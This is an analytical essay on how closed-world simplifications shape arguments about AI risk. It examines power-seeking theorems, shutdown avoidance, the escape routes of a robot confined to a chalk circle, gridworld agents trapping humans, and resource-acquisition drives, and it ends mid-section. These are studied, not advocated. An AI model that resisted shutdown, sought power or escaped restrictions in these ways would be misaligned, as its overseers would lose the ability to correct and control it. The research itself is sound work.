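# Closed-world assumptions in arguments about advanced AI

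## What a closed-world assumption is and how to test an argument for one

A closed-world assumption treats whatever a description leaves out as nonexistent. The term comes from logic and database theory, where it means counting a statement as false if it is not in a list of facts and does not follow from them. Many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, both that it will be dangerous and that it will be safe, depend on a similar step. Someone works out what would happen in a simplified world, perhaps one with a single AI, a fixed stock of resources and laws that never change, and then draws a conclusion about the real world. Only some of these conclusions still hold when the simplification is removed.

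### Timetables and allergy records

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the assumption its name and a formal statement. Reiter studied programs that answer questions by proving things from stored facts. Write $DB$ for the stored facts and $P(c)$ for a simple positive statement, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". The closed-world assumption adds the denial of every such statement that the stored facts do not imply, and the program answers from the enlarged set:

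$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, the program works from $DB$ alone, and a statement it can neither prove nor refute stays unknown. Reiter gives the example of a school with four teachers, a to d. Teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, and teacher c teaches C. When asked who does not teach B, a program that uses the closed-world assumption answers c and d. Under the open-world assumption, it can name nobody, because the stored facts don't rule out that c and d also teach B.

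The closed reading is safe for an airline timetable because the airline that keeps the list also decides which flights exist, so nobody will operate a flight that is missing from it. Reiter is explicit that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain".

A patient's allergy record looks much like a timetable, but nobody knows all of a patient's allergies. *Patient Allergies and Electronic Health Records* (Doyle, 2017) describes a 40-year-old woman who arrived for a CT scan with contrast dye. Her electronic record listed no allergies. The technician asked her anyway, and she said contrast had given her hives, so staff gave her protective medication before the scan. An investigation later found that a medical assistant had deleted the entry because the reaction was not a "true" allergy, and had then forgotten to ask where else to record it.

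Blank allergy entries are common in medical records. Cojocariu, Secades Barbado and colleagues (2017), in *Abstracts from the Food Allergy and Anaphylaxis Meeting 2016*, reviewed 1,408 medical histories from health centres in Pamplona. Doctors had recorded no known allergies in 824 of them, and another 275 had no allergy entry. A closed-world search for patients without allergies would return all 1,099, although nobody had recorded an answer for a quarter of them. NICE, the British institute that issues clinical guidelines, tells clinicians to enter "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". They must also confirm the entry with the patient before prescribing. This is an open-world rule, and the third entry keeps later readers from mistaking an unknown allergy status for no allergy.

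A closed-world assumption can contradict what one already knows. Suppose the only stored fact is "$P(a)$ or $P(b)$". Neither $P(a)$ nor $P(b)$ follows from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the stored fact. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in Horn databases, where no stored statement offers a choice between positive facts. Knowledge about the future often does include such a choice. For example, a person may be confident that either a government or a competitor will respond to a new AI system without knowing which. If that person leaves out both responses because neither is certain, they contradict their own belief that at least one will occur.

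### The bridge that nobody mentioned

Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagines giving this puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The questioner objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and the man replies that it doesn't rule one out. He then proposes a helicopter, a winged horse, and having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When the questioner gives him the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

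The man's logic is sound, because nothing in the wording rules out a bridge. The puzzle has a determinate answer only because setters and solvers share a convention that the statement is complete. McCarthy's formal version of this convention, circumscription, lets a reasoner suppose that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. Conclusions reached this way are provisional, because adding a premise such as "there is a bridge a mile upstream" can undo them, whereas an ordinary proof stays valid when premises are added. McCarthy's *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* explains that such conclusions are conjectures that the stated facts include everything relevant. Someone who met the six travellers on an actual riverbank would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and presumably check for one.

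McCarthy thinks one cannot simply assign the bridge a low probability, because people settle on the ordinary reading before the bridge occurs to them, and nobody puts a probability on a possibility they haven't thought of. Forecasts about AI have the same weakness, because the percentages given to a list of scenarios add up to 100 whether or not the list is complete.

### From databases to arguments about AI

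Reiter's rule is about databases. The term applies more loosely to arguments, because an argument has no fixed store of facts and its author seldom says that everything omitted is absent. But the inference is the same. An author describes a world, derives what an AI would do in it, and concludes that a real AI would do the same. That conclusion follows only if nothing omitted would have changed the result.

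In these arguments, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the standard model, an agent that is unsure what will happen picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An AI is aligned if its goals match what its designers intended, and misaligned otherwise.

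Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as surviving and acquiring resources. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells shoes could both use more computers. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that leading arguments that AI systems would seek power appeal to this thesis.

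Five closed-world assumptions turn up again and again:

- Fixed resources: the total that the parties share out cannot grow, so one party's gain is another's loss.
- Single agent: only one AI matters, and nobody else responds strategically.
- Static environment: technology, defences and other people's behaviour stay as they are while the AI changes.
- Fixed institutions: no new laws, contracts, agreements or enforcement bodies appear.
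- Closed list of options: the agent can choose only among the actions that the model or test names.

These assumptions overlap in some cases. For example, a new treaty breaks the assumption of fixed institutions, and if it changes how rival companies behave, it also breaks the assumption of a static environment.

### The audit

Planners have long had a version of this problem. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) describes a method, developed in a military setting, for finding the assumptions on which a plan rests. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends on it, and vulnerable if events could plausibly overturn it. In a plan for a romantic dinner on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly solid on a spouse's birthday. Dewar worries most about assumptions that planners don't notice they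 are making, such as that the guest likes seafood.

An assumption is load-bearing if the argument's conclusion does not follow without it. Any other simplification is a harmless idealisation, no matter how false it is. The same simplification can be harmless for one conclusion and load-bearing for another. For example, the river puzzle leaves out how quickly the rowers tire, which does not matter for the number of crossings but matters a good deal for whether the group will get across before dark.

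To test an argument for a closed-world assumption, an auditor writes out its premises, adding unstated ones until the conclusion follows, and then looks for the step that would fail if the world contained something the argument omits. The auditor replaces the assumption behind that step with a more realistic one, leaves the rest of the argument unchanged, and works out the conclusion again. Changing two assumptions at once would make it unclear which one affected the conclusion. The conclusion may become stronger or weaker, no longer follow, give way to a different one, or stay the same.

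The river puzzle can produce all five results. Someone has to row the two-person boat back, so each round trip moves a net one person across, and six people would need nine crossings even if it didn't matter who was left with whom. Keeping the missionaries from being outnumbered raises the minimum to eleven. If each crossing takes ten minutes, the conclusion is that the party needs at least 110 minutes.

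| New fact | Assumption it relaxes | New conclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat leaks, and someone must bail for five minutes between crossings | Static environment | At least 160 minutes | Strengthened |
| A third person can hang on to the outside of the boat | Closed list of options | Five crossings, 50 minutes | Weakened |
| There is a bridge nearby | Closed list of options | The boat sets no minimum time | Dissolved |
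| A sea monster attacks boats | Single agent | The party should not set out by boat | Replaced |
| A stranger watches from the bank and does nothing | Single agent | At least 110 minutes | Unaffected |

Two of these rows relax the same assumption, that there is a single agent, with quite different results. A critic who shows that an argument leaves out other agents must therefore also show that those agents would do something that changes the conclusion and that they are likely to exist. Likelihood matters because anyone can propose something that would change the conclusion, such as a winged horse. The effect of relaxing one assumption can also depend on another. The monster matters a great deal to a party that must use the boat, but not to one with a bridge. An argument that depends on two assumptions therefore needs a further test with both relaxed together. No audit can guarantee that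 every assumption has been found. Dewar acknowledges this about plans and recommends showing the list to outsiders, who often add something obvious that the planners missed.

Some authors state their simplifications openly. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) assumes that AI companies race forward and take only the most basic precautions against an AI takeover. She says she chose these assumptions as a good starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. Her conclusion is conditional on them, so evidence that companies are more careful does not refute it, although it does count against the conclusion when a reader repeats it without the condition.

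### What a model needs before it can settle anything

Each omitted detail that is put back into a model makes the model harder to solve. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a model would have to contain before it could inform a debate about human extinction. In its opening example, Alice has built a rocket and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. To check Bob's argument, Alice needs a model that represents the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion and the travel time. The model can be inaccurate in many other ways, but if its Moon stands still, it will predict a hit whether or not Bob is right, because its builder has already assumed an answer to the point in dispute. Meeting these conditions is not enough, since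 a model with a moving Moon may omit the Moon's diameter, and then it cannot distinguish a near miss from a landing.

They use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The name comes from Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument they examine has four premises. The first is that people will specify their values imperfectly. The second is that an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. The third is that enough of this disruption kills people, because they depend on those surroundings. The fourth is that restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. To illustrate the fourth, they describe a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act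 for it, build a second robot that the order does not cover, rub out the chalk, or find a method nobody foresaw.

From these premises Kovarik and colleagues derive conditions on any useful model. What people care about cannot be a basic element of the model, as it would be if the agent had one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm". The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything. Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In addition, at least one of the following must be true:

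- The world contains other agents, or powerful optimising processes, that react flexibly to what the agent does. The negotiation game Diplomacy, played against clever humans, has such agents, while the computer game The Sims does not.
- The agent can make copies of itself.
- Any constraints on the agent sit inside the world, where the agent might interfere with them.
- The world has dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about.

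These match the robot's four ways out of the circle. A model with none of them cannot test whether restrictions on a powerful AI would hold, so nobody can properly use it to reassure people or to alarm them about those restrictions. The modeller must also have been trying to represent the thing in question. The rules of chess, for example, model a chess game well but a medieval war poorly.

Solvability is a separate requirement. A model is solvable, roughly, if an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the agent and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker are solvable, as are simple Markov decision processes, in which one decision-maker moves among a fixed set of states (the setting of the power-seeking theorems), but the real world is not. Each of the other conditions tends to make a model harder to analyse, and none of the environments that Kovarik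 and colleagues use to illustrate how the conditions differ is solvable. They worry that a model detailed enough to inform the debate may be too complex to solve, while experiments may require building the systems that could be dangerous. Extinction risk might then be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real.

They don't prove that a model can't be both rich and solvable, and they take no side on the risk itself. Their hypothesis also concerns optimisation without limit, which may never be achievable. An unsolvable model can still be used for experiments. They also have some hope that researchers could split the question into parts simple enough to study separately. Relaxing one assumption at a time is a modest attempt at this, and it works less well where the parts interact.

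### Details that hide a danger

Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that work well in much of science and engineering but that alignment researchers cannot take for granted. Boundedness means the forces involved have known limits. Direct access means researchers can experiment on the thing they study, and iteration means they can fail safely and try again. "Relaxed ergodicity" means an average over what a system might do now is a good guide to what it will do later. The "Newtonian" assumption is that a system responds to a push in a straightforward way. Closedness means researchers can study a phenomenon by itself or in simplified surroundings.

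Shimi illustrates closedness with computer security. Side-channel attacks on secure systems exploit physical details, such as the processor's power consumption, that formal descriptions of those systems generally leave out. A powerful optimiser would exploit any such routes it could find, so a model that omits them could hide the problem the researchers were worried about.

Shimi warns about omissions that hide a danger, but omissions can also exaggerate one, as leaving out the bridge makes the river look harder to cross than it is. Objecting that a model is too simple therefore supports neither side until someone has added the missing piece and worked through the result.

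The six assumptions can also fail together. For example, if nothing limits how bad a first failure could be, trying again is no longer a safe way to learn. Shimi criticizes researchers who never ask whether the assumptions hold, but does not insist that all six are false in every case, and welcomes arguments that one of them holds.

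## Power-seeking theorems: one agent and a fixed set of states

For years the case for instrumental convergence was informal, and critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied that it attributed human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized the argument by proving that in many simplified worlds, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. These worlds contain one agent and a fixed set of states, and the conclusions people draw from the theorems depend on both simplifications.

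### The model

The setting is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a finite set of actions. A fixed rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function $R$ assigns every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. A reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value at $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 97% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

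A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. It is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy yields starting from state $s$.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent the range of goals by a probability distribution $D$ over reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent would do from $s$ on average:

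$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it can't control. The total can grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into a weighted average per step. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

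### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's running example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown leads only to itself. The left and right rooms each have an entrance and two spots. In the left room, the agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1. In the right room, it can stay at either R1 or R2, or move between them. Neither room has a way out.

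Suppose $D$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent at R1 can settle at whichever spot in the right room is better. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3. L1 comes in between, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. Its POWER is

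$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

These figures measure how well an agent does on average, not the share of goals that favour each choice. That share is also easy to calculate for a very patient agent, one that cares only about its long-run average reward. With the same uniform rewards, going right is best for 47% of goals, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. About three in four goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown offers only one place to end up and the rooms offer several.

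All of this depends on the choice of $D$. If the only reward function in $D$ rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To get a result that does not depend on $D$, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. For example, if one state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, there are eight permutations. Three put the reward in the left room, three in the right room, one in the shutdown state, and one in the starting state, where it doesn't affect what the agent does next.

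The proof that going right beats going left is short. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, then swapping the rewards of the two rooms (entrance with entrance, L1 with R1, L2 with R2) makes right strictly better. After the swap, everything the agent could do on the left it can do on the right for the same reward. Anything it can still do on the left matches something it could do on the right before the swap, which was worth less than the best option on the left. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left can never be strictly better under a majority of the permutations.

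Going right can be optimal for more functions than going left, because some functions make it optimal both before and after the swap. Suppose L2 is worth 1, R1 is worth 0.7 and everything else is worth 0. A patient agent goes right, since stepping back and forth on the left earns only 0.5 a step on average. After the swap, R2 is worth 1, and the agent goes right again.

Turner and colleagues generalise this pairing argument. If one state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most permutations. A similar theorem shows that, for any given state, patient agents do not end up there under most permutations, provided that they could stay forever in at least two others. This applies to shutdown, but it also applies to the exact centre of a room, where patient robots therefore tend not to idle. A robot can cross the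 centre of a room on its way somewhere else, but it cannot leave shutdown, so a robot that does best elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

An action that seeks POWER can also be suboptimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three endings, and the other leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. The first state has more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is a detour for any agent that wants one of the two shared endings, so going there is optimal for only a third of goals.

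### Which idealisations matter

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, but the power-seeking results mostly don't depend on optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended them to any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and to many cruder procedures. The proof requires that someone could point the same procedure at different goals by changing a parameter.

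The step from the theorems to harm is much weaker. People can appear in the model only as part of the rule that fixes the next state, with no goals or POWER of their own, so it contains nobody whom the agent could harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Someone who cites the theorems as proof that AI will take power from people is therefore relying on the conjecture, which a model with one agent can't confirm or refute.

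Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a further gap between the claim that power would help many kinds of agent reach their goals and the stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the stronger claim. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank for it, even with no chance of being caught, because other things matter too. The theorems represent everything an agent cares about in its reward function, which could include a penalty for harming others. Whether it does depends on the particular reward function, and the theorems are about most permutations of one.

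### Dreamland

A designer can change the list of states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network in which every state is one step from every other. The agent can never leave and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures include a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now favours Dreamland instead of the rooms.

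When the patient agent's rewards are uniformly random, shutdown is best for 24% of goals. If ten dream states replace shutdown, entering Dreamland is best for 76% of goals, and with a hundred dream states it is best for 97%. The rooms are unchanged, and the agent has no more influence on the outside world in Dreamland than it would after shutdown.

Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger has an easy remedy, which is to build a Dreamland and tell the agents about it. They could reply, more plausibly, that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike and value them alike. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depends on that prediction.

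The dilemma defeats the counting argument, but it does not show that an AI would accept shutdown. An AI that wants to prove theorems, and counts only proofs in the outside world, has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, because it can't produce proofs that count in either. That reason comes from what the AI wants. So once the list of states is open, the formal argument's conclusion no longer follows, and the argument that replaces it relies on a premise about the kinds of goals AI systems are likely to have.

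Redescribing the states can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the physical situation stays the same, but each state now includes a log of every action the agent has taken. If two actions are available at each step, a running agent has 1,024 possible histories over the next ten steps, whichever room it chose. If each whole history gets an independent reward, the right room loses its advantage. Shutdown looks far worse than before, because an agent that has shut down takes no further actions and so has only one possible history.

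### From most permutations to actual systems

Even with an agreed list of states, we still need a reason to treat the permutations of an agent's reward function as evidence about that agent. The usual reason is that an agent that values shutdown could easily have ended up with some permutation of its values, and since most of those permutations favour staying on, we should expect many of a large number of trained agents to resist shutdown. Thorstad accepts that most permutations favour staying on, but doubts that an intelligent agent with reasonably good training could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would favour robbery, but a slightly different upbringing would not have produced the swap. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of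 permutations that favour crime, but does not make crime any more likely.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, they note, so the permutations are not all equally likely, but it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for bad power-seeking. In May 2023, Turner added a note to a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, saying that the post's narrow claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argues that reward functions are not goals. In training, reward mostly serves to update the network that chooses actions, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate matter. The later post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues more generally that the world determines which plans are available and what an AI would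 give up by choosing each one, but that predicting danger also requires an assumption about how the AI chooses.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* applies ordinary expected utility theory directly to random desires, without using permutations. It finds some real tendencies, though weaker ones than the argument for catastrophe needs. Agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and leave more choices open later. These tendencies can conflict, because a power-seeking first step often opens up more plans, but those plans are often less predictable. Gallow has "no idea" which effect will be stronger in a given decision. Disempowering people may also fail to keep options open, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with.

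### Adding a second agent

A model can represent people only if it includes at least one more agent with goals of its own. POWER measures what an agent can achieve by acting optimally, but with two agents, each one's optimal behavior depends on what the other does. One could assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to the other's, but a game may have several equilibria, and POWER would then have no definite value.

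Edouard Harris and Simon Suo got around this in experiments in 2022 by having the agents learn one after the other. A "human" agent first learned an optimal policy for each of its possible reward functions while the "AI" moved at random, as though nobody had built it yet. The researchers then froze the human's policies, and the AI learned the best response to each of them. They then calculated the POWER of both agents in every joint state, averaging over many pairs of reward functions. The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would be effectively fixed while it learned.

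On a three-by-three grid, the human and the AI can each be in any of nine cells, which gives 81 joint states. When the two agents have the same rewards, they have equal POWER in each state. The human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the AI, which learned second, makes better use of a good position. When the rewards are unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. The human then has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, while the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is.

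This seems to support the conjecture about harm, since agents with unrelated goals end up valuing opposite situations, but the result depends on how the experiment assigns rewards. It draws a separate reward for every joint state, so each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. When the AI moves, the rewards that the human can reach all change. The agents can share a cell, so neither ever blocks the other. If each agent cared only about its own cell, the human's POWER would therefore depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's, and the correlation over all 81 joint states would be exactly zero. The correlation is negative because each agent's goals involve the other's position, even though the two agents' rewards are unrelated in value. That may well be realistic for people and a powerful AI sharing a planet, but it is an assumption of the model.

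Harris and Suo also varied how closely the two agents' goals agreed, by giving them identical rewards in some fraction of cases and unrelated rewards in the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero once their rewards correlated at about 0.2, and to 1 when their rewards matched completely. The 0.2 threshold depends on this way of mixing the cases. Harris and Suo point out that correlation is also a poor guide to safety, because the AI's favourite outcome could be the human's worst even if their rewards agree almost everywhere else.

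They then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells. The agents' POWER was again negatively correlated when they could pass through each other. Forbidding them to share a cell changed the result in a direction that depended on how far ahead they looked:

- For short-sighted agents, the rule reduced the conflict. An agent next to another one loses a move, so both had less POWER when they were side by side, and both did better by keeping their distance.
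- For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER in the same states.

Trapping the human became valuable rather abruptly as Harris and Suo increased the discount rate. A test with short-sighted agents would have suggested that physical contact makes them less hostile. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs and anecdotal examples, not a systematic survey.

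Freezing the human assumes a static environment. The human never learns to stay out of the corridor, to offer the AI a deal, or to switch the AI off before it becomes dangerous. The researchers also calculate the human's POWER using the policies it learned before the AI arrived. So the experiments relax the single-agent assumption by relying on another closed-world assumption, which may cause part of the conflict they measure. If the human kept learning, conflict could fall because the human would avoid traps, or rise because it would set its own. The freeze reasonably models an AI that changes much faster than anyone can respond, but not one that companies release in stages while others watch and adjust.

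### When one player's power is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner studied POWER in games with several players, without freezing anyone's learning. They define a player's POWER as the reward that the player could get by replying in the best possible way, averaged over the goals the player might have, while the others keep to their current strategies. Their result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total $c$:

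$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i \;\ge\; c$$

The two sides are equal exactly when every player is already making a best reply, which is a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's best reply earns at least as much as what the player actually does, and the players' actual earnings add up to $c$. Any excess on the left comes from mistakes that somebody could correct or exploit.

In chess, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, so the payoffs sum to 0. Two beginners can each have a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, because either could beat the other's actual play by playing perfectly. As they improve, the total falls towards 0, and more POWER for one player means less for the other. Power is therefore scarce in constant-sum games between skilled players, which makes the conjecture about harm more plausible for capable AI systems than for clumsy ones.

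But this scarcity follows from assuming a constant total, which is the assumption of fixed resources applied to rewards. Suppose, for example, that two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. When both keep right, each is making the best reply to the other, and each has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. Neither driver loses anything when they improve their play. How scarce power is between people and AI systems would depend on how far their goals conflict, and the theorem covers only complete conflict.

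Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which power is not scarce. A group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion. Each can bring about any outcome, and in this sense has absolute power. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and refuse to defer, because I can then get my way only if you can't stop me. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

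### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney also asks what remains of the thesis without the Markov model and its special assumptions about rewards. (A different theorem, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, assumes an agent that allocates resources among regions.) In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a finite decision tree to a final outcome. At each point it has a set of available lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out nothing except total indifference. Tarsney then compares four ways in which one situation, A, can offer more power than another, B.

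| Why A offers more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery in B and some others, after some relabelling of the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction, after some relabelling | It is more likely to choose A |

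The first row gives a better argument for self-preservation than counting states does. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, so it has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. This argument also holds up against Dreamland if the outcomes are events in the outside world, because all the dream states lead to the same lottery over those events. Defining outcomes this way assumes that the agent doesn't care what it dreams. The argument also requires that a surviving agent really could get the same result by doing nothing, which may not be true if people behave differently around a machine that is still running.

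Few real choices fit any of the four rows, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no power ranking covering every pair of situations can guarantee, for every distribution of utilities, that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, the agent in situation A can veto one, and the other three each get a probability of 1/3. In situation B, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three each get 1/6.

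An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. In A it vetoes the bad outcome and expects a utility of 1, whereas in B it expects 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and it expects 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. For both kinds of agent, any of the four outcomes may be the one whose utility differs from the rest, so neither kind favours a particular outcome in advance. Tarsney's conditions allow other utility functions too, but a distribution can concentrate arbitrarily closely on either kind of agent. Whether A or B offers more power therefore depends on the kind of goals the agent has.

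Ranking all states by POWER requires choosing $D$, and that choice supplies the information about goals that a prediction needs. The theorems about permutations do not require this choice, but they leave many pairs of states unranked.

### How much power is within reach

The gaps in the ranking matter less near the top. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no situation has a higher expected utility for any agent. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes to expected utility.

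Whether the agent should seek absolute power depends on its chance of success and on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and that a successful bid for absolute power brings the best outcome and a failed bid the worst. If the agent expects 0.2 without bidding, it should bid whenever its chance of success is above 20%, but if it expects 0.9, it needs a chance above 90%. Tarsney makes the same point in general terms, arguing that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they can already expect a very good outcome without it or seeking it has very serious downsides.

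In a multipolar world, several AIs, firms or states hold power and none can dominate the rest. Even the most powerful agents have little chance of gaining absolute power, and seeking it is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that in such a world instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI agents will do. The thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.

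Even if the theorems predict little about whether an AI will seek power, it doesn't follow that AI will be safe. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems have anything like random goals. Their training might predictably leave them with little interest in power, or with goals that make their power harmless.

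Relaxing the assumptions therefore has mixed effects. The theorem about shutdown no longer gives a stable answer once a designer can add states, though a narrower argument still holds for agents that care about the outside world. Replacing random permutations with trained goals weakens the prediction to the extent that training works. Adding a second agent strengthens the conjecture about harm when that agent has conflicting goals, learns more slowly than the AI and competes with it for a fixed total, because the AI then gains by limiting the other agent's options. But if the second agent can fight back, a bid for power is less likely to succeed and leaves the AI worse off if it fails, which weakens the prediction that the AI will make one.

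## Resource acquisition: a fixed stock to divide

POWER measures how well placed an agent is, but not what it would take or from whom. An older, more specific argument concludes that an AI with almost any goal would try to acquire matter and energy, including the matter and energy people depend on.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) would all help it play chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt when it obtains them. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would break into other machines and steal resources.

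*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with refining this idea in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that is told to make paperclips and eventually turns as much matter as it can into them.

Few people would give an AI an unlimited goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but a limited goal may still give it a reason to acquire resources. An AI that has to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees could use extra resources for spare heaters, better weather forecasts and guards. Each addition makes failure a little less likely, although the benefit shrinks quickly and may soon be too small to justify acquiring more.

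Sharadin objects that gathering extreme amounts of resources does not generally promote a goal better than gathering moderate amounts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies that extreme amounts would help more with many open-ended goals. The objection seems right about the greenhouse AI, which soon has nothing worthwhile left to buy, and the reply seems right about the paperclip maximizer, which can always use more resources to make paperclips.

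### A universe made of regions

Some critics of the resource argument expect a powerful AI simply to leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to find out when it would. Their universe consists of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

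$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

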